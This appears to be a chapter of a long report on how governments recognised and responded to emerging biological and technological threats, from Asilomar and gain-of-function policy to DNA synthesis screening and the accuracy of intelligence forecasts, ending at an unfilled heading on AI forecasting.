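| October 1979: the CIA reports rumours of an accident at a suspected weapons institute | March 1980: the DIA concludes that the Soviet Union probably has an illegal programme | September 1992: Russia, the United States and Britain agree on visits to one another's sites |

By these dates, Western recognition took about five months and the response took almost thirteen years. The 1992 agreement was political and soon lapsed, so it only loosely counts as a response. Counting the joint protest of May 1990 instead would shorten the delay to about ten and a half years, but the protest created no rule or organisation. Counting the rise in American spending on biological defence during the 1980s would shorten it to a few years. The Soviet programme had been expanding for most of a decade before the first warning,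 so it ran for nearly twenty years before the West obtained any agreed access to it.

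## How did genetic research come to be treated as a security risk?

In the early 1970s, while the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its weapons institutes, Western biologists began to worry that their own experiments could cause accidents. In 1974 they paused part of their work, and two years later the American government adopted safety rules based on their advice. Governments paid little attention to the deliberate misuse of published genetic research until 2001, and the United States still controls this risk mainly through conditions on research grants.

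### The pause of 1974

Biologists typically make recombinant DNA by joining a piece of foreign DNA to a small carrier, such as a plasmid (a ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own). They then put the combined DNA into bacteria, which copy it. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into the bacterium *E. coli*. Colleagues objected because the virus caused tumours in hamsters and *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and Berg postponed the experiment.

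In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The scientists admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that worthwhile work would suffer. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting.

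Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. TIME's *Doomsday* compared the pause to the physicists' attempt at secrecy in 1939. Berg's group had an easier task than Szilard, since it asked scientists only to delay a few experiments for some months and left everyone free to publish.

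### How Asilomar matched precautions to hazards

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with lawyers and journalists present. They had almost no data on the hazards. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, described estimates of the risk as "difficult and intuitive at first". The participants nevertheless agreed that most work should resume, with containment as strict as the estimated risk required:

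| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from microbes that exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets |
| Moderate | Putting random pieces of mammal or bird DNA into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened bacteria |
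| High | Work that could make an organism severely harmful | Airlocks, showers on leaving, filtered or incinerated exhaust air |
| Too serious for existing facilities | Copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, or genes for toxins | Deferred |

The most original idea was to weaken the bacteria so that they would die outside the laboratory. NIH's later rules required that, in one class of weakened bacteria, no more than one cell in 100 million could preserve the foreign DNA under natural conditions. If a worker spilled a million such cells, the expected number that could do so would be at most 0.01. Without the weakening, safety would have depended entirely on preventing spills. Berg and colleagues insisted that researchers test the weakened strains rigorously before relying on them.

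### What the meeting left out

David Baltimore, who opened the Asilomar meeting, told participants that they would not discuss biological warfare or the ethics of altering human genes. The meeting's final statement does not mention deliberate misuse. Yet the working group on plasmids, which had helped prepare for the meeting, had suggested that military use might be the greatest danger and wanted a treaty to forbid it.

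The organisers had practical reasons for leaving out misuse. They had less than four days to reach agreement, and most of those present knew more about handling microbes than about arms control. Governments also seemed to have dealt with misuse already, since the Biological Weapons Convention was to take effect the following month. The precautions the organisers chose would do little against it, because airlocks and weakened bacteria protect the public only if the researcher is trying to contain the microbes.

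### The NIH guidelines and their relaxation

NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They followed the Asilomar scheme and bound only institutions that took NIH money, although many companies chose to comply.

Evidence soon suggested that the guidelines were stricter than necessary. In 1977, microbiologists concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was too weak to establish itself in the human gut. That year, biologists also discovered that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a random animal gene was unlikely to work in a bacterium. In an experiment close to the one people had feared, NIH scientists then put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

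In 1975, Berg and colleagues wrote that many hazards might prove "less serious and/or less probable than we now suspect". Researchers spent some time and money complying with the early rules, but NIH could loosen them without asking Congress to repeal a law.

In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing the guidelines with ones that would cover research based on the danger it creates rather than the technique it uses. The existing guidelines apply to work with recombinant or synthetic DNA, however harmless, and leave out natural pathogens. According to a comparison by NIH (2026), the draft would cover natural microbes that cause human disease, as well as toxins and genetically modified organisms, if the work poses a known or potential risk to health. Public comment closed on 19 October.

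### Mousepox, anthrax and a virus built from mail-order DNA

Early in 2001, researchers in Canberra reported that they had accidentally made the mousepox virus more lethal. They had added a gene to the virus in an attempt to make mice infertile and so control mouse plagues. The altered virus killed mice that should have resisted it, including many vaccinated ones. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and the result implied that a similar change might defeat the smallpox vaccine. The researchers had consulted officials and decided to publish, partly to warn others.

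In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Five people died and seventeen others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biological defence laboratory. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a trusted specialist with skill and material that an outsider would lack.

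Congress responded in 2002 with a law that required laboratories holding listed pathogens to register and their staff to undergo background checks. Spending on biological defence rose from less than $1 billion a year to several billion. Much of it paid for new laboratories, so many more people learned to handle the pathogens the government was trying to guard.

In July 2002 a team at Stony Brook, New York, announced that it had made infectious poliovirus from the published genetic sequence and pieces of DNA ordered by mail. Until then, keeping a virus from people who might misuse it had meant securing the samples. *Science* published the paper, which some members of Congress condemned. The following February a group of journal editors agreed that they might occasionally have to alter or reject a paper because it was too dangerous to publish. In 2010 the US government issued its first guidance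 to companies that sell DNA.

### The Fink report and its advisory board

The National Research Council asked Gerald Fink, an American geneticist, to lead a study of how to keep biology from helping terrorists without crippling it. His committee's report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, came out in October 2003 and appeared as a book in 2004. It identified seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began:

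- making a vaccine ineffective
- making a pathogen resistant to useful drugs
- making a microbe more harmful
- helping a pathogen to spread more easily
- changing the species it infects
- helping it to escape detection
- making it easier to use as a weapon

Fink's committee proposed that the local committees set up under the NIH guidelines check for these experiments, and that scientists and journals decide what to publish, without a new law. It also proposed a national board of scientists and security specialists to advise them. The government announced such a board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, in March 2004, and it first met in June 2005. The board could recommend, but not order, that a journal hold back a paper.

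That autumn the board reviewed a paper on reconstructing the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic and supported its publication, six years before the board faced its hardest case.

### The dispute over bird flu

The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed nearly 60 per cent of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from one person to another. In 2011 two NIH-funded projects, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, each produced a related virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

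In December 2011 the advisory board recommended that *Nature* and *Science* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a pause that was meant to last sixty days but went on for a year. Scientists who wanted full publication argued that health officials could watch wild viruses for the same mutations, and that nobody would prepare for a danger they thought impossible. Their opponents doubted that surveillance was good enough for the information to be useful, and pointed out that the papers would be permanently available to everyone.

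Nobody could find a workable way to give the details only to people who needed them. A World Health Organization meeting in February favoured full publication. In March the advisory board reviewed revised manuscripts, which made clear that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets than many had supposed. The board changed its advice and supported publishing both papers, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by twelve votes to six for Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence under European rules on dual-use goods before he sent his paper to *Science*. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

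The board had taken up the question after the experiments were finished, when it was too late to control anything except what was published about them. On the day the board began its second review, the government tried to correct this with a policy that required federal agencies to look for risky projects among those they funded.

The debate then returned to accidents, since a virus that escaped from a laboratory would be dangerous whether or not anyone had published it. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and a colleague used past infections in secure laboratories to estimate that each laboratory doing this kind of flu research had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic each year. Fouchier, who took into account the extra precautions in his own laboratory, replied that such an event would happen less than once in billions of years. The two estimates differ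 by a factor of more than a million, and no record of accidents was long enough to show which was closer to the truth.

### From review to a ban on funding

During the summer of 2014 federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and H5N1 samples, and NIH found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. In October the Obama administration stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. The term covers work that gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, although scientists have never agreed on its limits. The rules then changed repeatedly:

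| Date | Measure | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | Policies on dual-use research | Required agencies, then institutions, to review work on fifteen pathogens and toxins |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | Stopped new money for some work on influenza, SARS and MERS |
| December 2017 | Review framework | Ended the pause and required a federal review before funding work expected to create or enhance a potential pandemic pathogen |
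| May 2024 | Combined policy | Widened the list of pathogens and merged the earlier reviews |
| July 2026 | New policy | Banned federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research on any pathogen |

The 2017 framework depended on officials at the funding agencies to refer projects, and they referred only a handful in its first five years. The Covid-19 pandemic then made the subject much more political. Some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory, while others thought the evidence pointed to animals. According to Reason (2025), fear of a pandemic caused by a laboratory accident was already mainstream before this argument.

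The 2024 policy never took effect. It was due to start on 6 May 2025 and institutions had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to replace it within 120 days. The White House complained in *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) that researchers had used "subjective interpretation" of earlier policies to evade oversight.

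The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July, more than ten months late. It lists seven outcomes that make research dangerous, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to drugs. The list is almost the same as in the 2012 policy, but that policy required reviews of work on fifteen agents, while the new one covers every agent and forbids funding if the research also "could result in significant negative societal consequences".

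Research that might produce one of the seven outcomes can still receive funding if a new independent board approves it. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals fall into either class, and the board can audit up to a quarter of the proposals declared harmless. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal biology funding for five years. The policy also bars funding for research in countries of concern.

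It is often hard to tell which of the two classes a project belongs to. A laboratory that studies how tuberculosis becomes resistant to a new drug may well produce resistant bacteria, so the classification depends on how bad the consequences could be. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that officials had suspended 40 projects since 2025 and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter oversight, told the outlet's source that the policy could prove too lax or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, thinks the policy will hamper the response to outbreaks. An ASM official argues in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* for spending on safer facilities instead.

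These objections are reasonable, but the earlier reviews had missed most of the research they were meant to catch. A single board with no stake in the grants is an improvement if it can work quickly. The policy gave agencies until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance to institutions, which have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The suspensions continue until the agencies issue their guidance and the review system is in place. The ban does not cover privately funded research, and according to the policy, stopping that research would take a new law.

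### How a supplier checks an order for DNA

Biologists now order most of the DNA they need from companies that make it to a specified sequence. A laboratory can also buy a benchtop synthesiser and make short pieces of DNA itself. Synthesis screening is meant to stop anyone from getting the genes of a dangerous pathogen either way.

A screening program compares each order with a database of known sequences. If the closest match belongs to a listed pathogen or toxin, the program flags the order, and a specialist checks what the sequence does and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. The company can then fill the order, ask for more evidence, or refuse and report it. Under the 2024 American rules, a match did not count if the same sequence also occurred in an unlisted organism, because related microbes share many ordinary genes.

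The length of the piece matters because short sequences often match by chance. DNA has four letters, so a sequence of n letters has 4ⁿ possible forms. A given ten-letter string is one of about a million possibilities and would appear by chance several times in a typical bacterium's genome. A fifty-letter string is one of about 10³⁰, so a match of that length is almost certainly not a coincidence. Companies still need specialists because real genes are not random.

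American guidance on nucleic acid screening was voluntary from 2010, as *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts. In April 2024 the White House told federally funded biologists to buy only from suppliers that screened their orders. Suppliers declared their own compliance, either on a public website or to the customer and the funding agency, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). The executive order of May 2025 then required a replacement for these rules too.

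The government issued that replacement on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after its deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, written by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out the main rules:

- Anyone using federal money for biology must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop machines, from certified suppliers.
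- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more letters, verify customers, report orders that raise concern, and keep records for at least eight years.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening programs and send red teams against the suppliers.
- A new benchtop machine must refuse any job that an approved program has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.

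The rules take full effect in October 2027. The most important change is that outside tests replace the suppliers' own assurances, because a company could previously meet the rules with a poor program. However, NIST may lack the money to do all this, since its duties under the policy depend on available funds.

The policy leaves several gaps. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Science* report, Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but worried about customers who spread short orders among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy does not cover the machines already in laboratories, and that people can alter a microbe without ordering DNA.

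The largest gap is that private buyers need not comply. Like Ware's computer owners, a supplier has little reason to pay for other people's safety, and a rival that skips screening can charge less. This helps explain why major DNA companies have asked Congress to regulate them. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) of 3 June, signed by scientists and former White House officials, also called for mandatory screening. In late 2026 each house of Congress had a bill before it, but neither bill had become law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American rules to influence foreign suppliers because they want to sell to American laboratories. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are developing their own measures.

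### Mirror life as a test of early recognition

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life uses only one form of each, with left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. Chemists can make the opposite forms, some of which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Nobody has yet made a mirror organism, which would consist entirely of these opposite forms.

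In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to build mirror cells, warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. The molecules of these bacteria would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. The immune system recognises microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so it might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably be unable to attack it either. If it found enough food, it might spread through the environment and infect people, animals and plants. The scientists thought the first mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and asked funders not to support its creation unless strong evidence showed it would be safe.

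One uncertain step in their reasoning is how well a mirror bacterium would feed in a world full of molecules with the opposite handedness. They thought it could plausibly grow, because some nutrients have no handedness and a few ordinary bacteria can live on these alone. Nobody can test the conclusion directly without making the organism.

Scientists discussed the warning about mirror organisms at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025. The American policy of July 2026, issued nineteen months after the warning, classed creating such organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which barred the work from federal funding. When the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) wrote about the policy that September, no government had banned the work by law, and scientists still disagreed about whether to ban it.

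Nineteen months is fast compared with the other cases, and the government made the rule before anyone could build mirror bacteria. But the ban was also unusually easy to adopt. No industry depended on mirror bacteria, the researchers with the most to lose had joined the warning, and mirror molecules for drugs remained legal. The government also added the ban in a footnote to a policy it was already writing for other reasons. The response looks fast partly because the nineteen months are counted from the scientists' detailed analysis, although a journalist had raised the danger in *Wired* as early as 2010.

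### Did self-governance work, or did it keep the law away?

Asilomar is often cited as a success for scientists who spotted a danger early and acted on it. MIRI noted this when it published a study by Katja Grace that set out to check the story. Much of the evidence supports that view. Researchers kept to the pause, the rules matched the estimated risk, and NIH changed them as knowledge improved. A law in 1976 might instead have locked in precautions against hazards that proved slight.

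Critics such as the historian Susan Wright argue that scientists limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out weapons, ethics and public participation, so that they could keep control of the problem. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1976. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills over the next two years. Scientists lobbied against them using the new evidence on safety, and none of the bills passed.

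Both accounts are right about accidents in the 1970s. Biologists wanted to avoid regulation, and they were also largely correct about the risk. Self-governance is a much less convincing protection against misuse, because it depends on people wanting to follow the rules. It also left the United States with a system of rules tied to public grants. That limitation mattered little when nearly all the experts worked in publicly funded laboratories, but private companies can now do the same work, and the system leaves out a growing share of it.

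### Dates for misuse of genetic research

| Warning | Recognition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| January 2001: the mousepox researchers warn that others could misuse work like theirs | March 2004: the government announces an advisory board on the danger | June 2005: the board first meets |

By these dates, the United States took a little over three years to recognise the danger and about four and a half to respond. The 2002 law came sooner, but it controlled stocks of known pathogens, not research that might create worse ones. If an advisory board is too weak to count as a response, the response came after just over eleven years, in March 2012, with the first policy on the research itself. Counting from the plasmid group's warning before Asilomar would make the delay to 2005 about thirty years, but that group was worried about military programmes, which the 1972 treaty already banned.

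## How often were warnings wrong, and how well can such threats be forecast?

Nobody knows what share of security warnings have been false, because most false ones leave few records. Researchers can study the famous false alarms because officials wrote down what they expected and later evidence showed what happened. Researchers have also begun to score thousands of forecasts. Intelligence analysts do well on the everyday questions that make up most of these tests, but the scores are little evidence of how well anyone can foresee rare disasters.

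### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket it had developed as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Many Americans feared that the Soviets would soon have far more of these missiles than the United States. The *National Intelligence Estimate* of early 1960 forecast 140 to 200 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, and the Air Force's intelligence chief expected a number near the top of that range. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in the 1960 presidential election.

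In September 1961, the agencies cut their figure to between 10 and 25 launchers in *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), but even that was too high. According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, there were only four missiles, though Air Force analysts had argued that there could be hundreds and CIA analysts that there were no more than a dozen. The forecast for mid-1961 was therefore at least 35 times too high.

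The Soviet Union had built few of its clumsy first ICBMs and was waiting for a better model, but American analysts could not detect this decision. Howard Stoertz, who worked on the estimates, explained in *Interview with Howard Stoertz* (1986), recorded for War and Peace in the Nuclear Age, that U-2 spy planes could not photograph enough of such a large country to establish the size of the programme. Satellites later provided the missing coverage. The Air Force also had a motive to favour high figures, because it wanted money for its own missiles. British analysts, who had much the same raw intelligence, judged the ICBMs more accurately but did poorly on medium-range missiles.

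Albert Wohlstetter (1974), an American nuclear strategist, complained that the missile gap had created a myth that the United States always overestimates its rivals. He pointed out that American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers had since been too low, and for much longer than they had been too high. He favoured stronger American forces, but his point about the numbers is still useful because analysts embarrassed by one kind of error may overcorrect.

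The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* shows that later missile forecasts also emphasised the worst case. In 1999 American agencies wrote that Iran "could" test an ICBM in the second half of the next decade. Iran did not, but the forecast was not strictly wrong, because "could" allows for either outcome. Politicians, however, tend to read such wording as a prediction.

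### Iraq's weapons

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had continued its weapons of mass destruction programmes. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that they did so because Saddam Hussein had used such weapons before, deceived outsiders about them and repeatedly obstructed UN inspectors. American forces invaded in March 2003 and found no such programmes.

The agencies had good reason to be suspicious, since Iraq had hidden a nuclear programme until 1991, but they mistakenly treated ambiguous evidence as confirmation. Most agencies thought the aluminium tubes Iraq was importing were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, notes that there was also evidence that the tubes were for conventional rockets, as they proved to be. He suggests that analysts may have erred partly because they were asked how likely it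 was that Iraq was building nuclear weapons, when they should have compared several explanations for the tubes. The agencies also relied on an Iraqi informant in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had invented his account of mobile germ laboratories.

### A terrorist attack by the end of 2013

In December 2008 the congressionally appointed Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism forecast in *World at Risk* that terrorists would "more likely than not" use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency". It expected a biological attack sooner than a nuclear one. The commission did not specify how many people would die, though people often remember the forecast as one of mass casualties. Henry Sokolski, a member of the commission, told the Arms Control Association for *WMD Commission Issues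 Findings* that the government estimate behind the forecast allowed for a single letter bomb that killed one person.

The deadline passed without such an attack. Mauroni (2014), in *Gauging the Risk from Bioterrorism*, found only hoaxes and a few failed attempts to use ricin, a plant poison. He doubted that government policy had prevented an attack, and thought terrorists might have lacked the interest or the ability.

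One failure does not disprove a forecast of slightly over 50 per cent, which should fail almost half the time. But the commission gave little basis for the figure. The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* objected at the time that, in more than 100 pages, its members never explained how they had reached it. A rough check was possible. By Spain's count, there had been two successful attacks on civilians with pathogens since 1945. At that rate, the chance of at least one more in five years was

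1 − e^(−5 × 2/63) ≈ 15 per cent

Better technology or more determined terrorists might have justified a higher figure, but the commission needed to show why they justified one more than three times as high. In January 2010 it repeated its warning of a major biological attack. Critics in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Biological Threats* (2010) replied that the commission was exaggerating the threat.

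### Why biological weapons are harder to make than they look

Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, scholars who have interviewed weapons scientists, argue that forecasters confuse access to information with the ability to use it. Making a published method work takes tacit knowledge, and often a team whose members have different skills and are used to working together.

Vogel studied the team that built poliovirus from mail-order DNA in 2002. The experiment was harder to repeat than it looked, because one step required an extract of human cells that even trained people found hard to prepare well. They had learned to do it by working alongside experienced colleagues. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found the same problem in the Soviet programme. The anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk had written instructions from the military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, but also needed specialists from there to get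 production working.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed. It then turned to sarin, a nerve gas, and killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Even the 2008 commission accepted that Aum's failure with biological weapons was a reason not to exaggerate the danger, in a passage quoted in The Register's *US WMD report* (2008).

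The 2001 anthrax letters also fit the argument if the FBI was right about the sender. But tacit knowledge explains only why attempts fail. The small number of attempts may have more to do with terrorists preferring guns and explosives, which are easier to obtain and more reliable. The need for such knowledge can also decline, as commercial kits and contract laboratories now do work that once took a skilled technician, so a forecast that was too alarming in 2008 might not be too alarming later.

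### The "cyber Pearl Harbor"

Winn Schwartau, a security writer, warned Congress in 1991 of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". In October 2012 Leon Panetta, the Secretary of Defense, said the United States could face a "cyber-Pearl Harbor", an attack that would cause physical destruction and loss of life. No cyberattack on the country has yet caused destruction and deaths on a scale close to that of Pearl Harbor.

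The forecasters were right that the systems were weak, as the Pentagon's 1997 exercise had shown, but they misjudged how attackers would use that weakness. Spies and extortionists usually benefit from keeping a network running. A government that blacked out American cities would have to expect retaliation, and the damage might not last. When Russian hackers cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours by operating switches by hand.

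Unlike the 2008 commission, Schwartau and Panetta gave no date, so the passage of time cannot prove their warnings wrong. The warnings may still come true, since the Chinese group Volt Typhoon seems to have been preparing for this kind of disruption. Meanwhile, the image of a single massive attack drew attention away from the steady theft and occasional sabotage that did most of the harm.

### Did preparation prevent a Y2K disaster?

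To save memory, many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year. On 1 January 2000 such a program would calculate the age of someone born in 1955 as 00 − 55, or −55. Programmers had known about the fault for decades. In the late 1990s some forecasters expected failures in banking, electricity and air traffic control, and a few expected society to break down. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more on checks and repairs.

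Very little went wrong. The Pentagon lost some of its ability to process spy satellite images for a few days. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated women's ages and gave more than 150 of them wrong assessments of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

Engineers who did the Y2K repairs say the small number of failures in January 2000 proves the repairs worked. Sceptics point to Italy, Russia and South Korea, which started late or spent much less and had few serious problems. The comparison supports the sceptics but doesn't settle the question, because some of these countries relied less on computers and all of them benefited from software that American companies had already corrected. They could also wait to see what failed and then repair it.

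Engineers confirmed that the fault was real when they moved the clocks forward on test machines. A large bank that did nothing would probably have had serious trouble. The forecasts of general collapse were much weaker, because they assumed that many systems would fail together and that people would be unable to work around the failures. Spending on essential systems was probably justified, while some of the late, indiscriminate checking was not. Nobody can say how the $300 billion divides between the two, because no comparable economy went into 2000 without repairs.

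### Signals, noise and failures that cannot be removed

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) gave the classic explanation of why warnings are missed. She distinguished signals, the clues that point to a real danger, from noise, the mass of irrelevant or misleading information around them. A signal is easy to pick out only after the event. In September 1941 Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships were in each, and American codebreakers read the message that autumn. The request looks like a clear warning now, but it did not stand out then because Japan was also asking about ships in Manila, Panama and other ports.

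Collecting more intelligence does not necessarily help, because it also adds noise. Wohlstetter argued that analysts need a hypothesis to judge which clues matter. But a hypothesis can also lead them to misread evidence, as in 2002, when analysts had a clear hypothesis about Iraq and fitted the aluminium tubes to it.

In a 1978 article, *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts argued that some intelligence failures are inevitable because each remedy creates another weakness. Analysts who always assume the worst raise so many alarms that leaders stop listening. An official devil's advocate soon becomes a routine that everyone ignores. In spring 1973, Israel made costly preparations for an Egyptian attack that did not come. When Egyptian troops massed again that October, Israeli intelligence mistook the buildup for an exercise until it was almost too late. Betts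 concluded that governments should plan to survive being surprised.

His argument should not excuse every mistake. CIA analysts in 1947 could have taken the shipments of Bitterfeld calcium more seriously without any new source or reform. The argument applies better to cases where the evidence supported two readings.

### Why most alarms are false when threats are rare

An invented example illustrates the trade-off that Betts described. A government receives 2,000 warnings over several years, and 20 of them (1 per cent) concern real threats. Officials can demand strong evidence before they raise an alarm, or act on weaker evidence.

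| | Strong evidence required | Weak evidence accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats that raise an alarm | 12 of 20 (60%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Harmless cases that raise an alarm | 40 of 1,980 (2%) | 297 of 1,980 (15%) |
| Share of alarms that are real | 12 of 52 (23%) | 18 of 315 (6%) |

In general, if p is the share of warnings that are real, h the share of real threats that raise an alarm and f the share of harmless cases that do, then

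share of alarms that are real = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

When p is small, the false alarms in the second term outnumber the real alarms unless f is tiny. Most alarms are false under both rules, even though the officials in the first column raise a false alarm in only one harmless case in 50.

Accepting weaker evidence catches six more threats and raises 257 more false alarms, about 43 for each extra threat. This is worthwhile only if missing a threat is more than 43 times as bad as responding to a false alarm. The consequences of responding therefore matter as much as the quality of the evidence. The United States could tolerate a long run of false alerts from the flights that looked for Soviet bomb debris, because each required only some further checks, whereas the response to the alarm about Iraq was a war.

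### How accurate are intelligence forecasts?

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the average of (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25.

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa from 2005 to 2011. The analysts had given each forecast a numerical probability in internal drafts, and outside experts judged what had happened. In 94 per cent of cases, the analysts had put the probability above 50 per cent for an event that happened or below 50 per cent for one that did not. Their Brier score was 0.074, where 0 is perfect. They tended to be underconfident, especially about difficult or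 important questions.

These results are very good. Mandel and Barnes left out forecasts that were too vague to score, but treating the ambiguous outcomes as partly right or unknown raised the score only to 0.090. Their follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined forecasts that used words such as "likely" and again found that the analysts had good accuracy but were underconfident. It found no sign that they did well mainly because the questions were easy.

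The events were not rare, however. The variance of the outcomes was 0.240. For yes-or-no events the variance equals q(1 − q), where q is the share that happened, so q was about 0.4 or 0.6. If only one event in 100 happens, a forecaster who always says "impossible" misses every one that does but scores 0.01, much better than the Canadians. Mandel and Barnes also showed that making the analysts' forecasts more extreme, which included rounding 10 per cent down to zero, improved their scores. That makes sense for their data but would be dangerous for warnings of catastrophe.

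Friedman found the opposite bias, overconfidence, in a much larger group. He surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO members and partners, who made 63,130 estimates. Statements they thought 90 per cent likely were true only 57 per cent of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and most would have done better by answering 50 per cent to every question.

He also tested for a bias towards false alarms. Half the officials estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and the other half estimated the chance of the reverse. The two averages should add to 100 per cent. Across 280 such questions they came to 110 per cent, so officials were too ready to believe whichever statement they saw. Reading for two minutes about earlier participants' overconfidence improved the average score from 0.291 to 0.274.

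The studies' results probably differ because they measured different things. Friedman's officials gave quick answers to survey questions, many of them outside their specialities. The Canadian analysts wrote about their own regions and had to defend each forecast to a manager. Friedman also describes a study closer to the subject of emergent weapons, in which Nicholas Miller analysed 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in American intelligence estimates. Miller found that the judgements were quite overconfident at first but improved over time.

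### How accurate are forecasts of military technology?

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assessed 81 forecasts from the 1990s about ground warfare around 2020. The sources included a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged whether each predicted technology existed anywhere in the world, giving partial credit for near misses. Average accuracy was 0.76, with 0.87 for forecasts about sensors, computing and communications, and 0.65 for those about weapons, armour and vehicles.

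This is more encouraging for people planning research than for people worried about being surprised by a new technology. Kott and Perconti did not count technologies that appeared without being forecast, which they call perhaps the most serious limitation of their work. They also excluded nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They counted a forecast as correct if the technology was ready at any time by 2020, so their score is of little use for judging timing, which is what the CIA got wrong in 1949. Fye and colleagues required the date to be roughly right and found that only 14 per cent of long-range technology forecasts succeeded.

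### Can AI forecast better?

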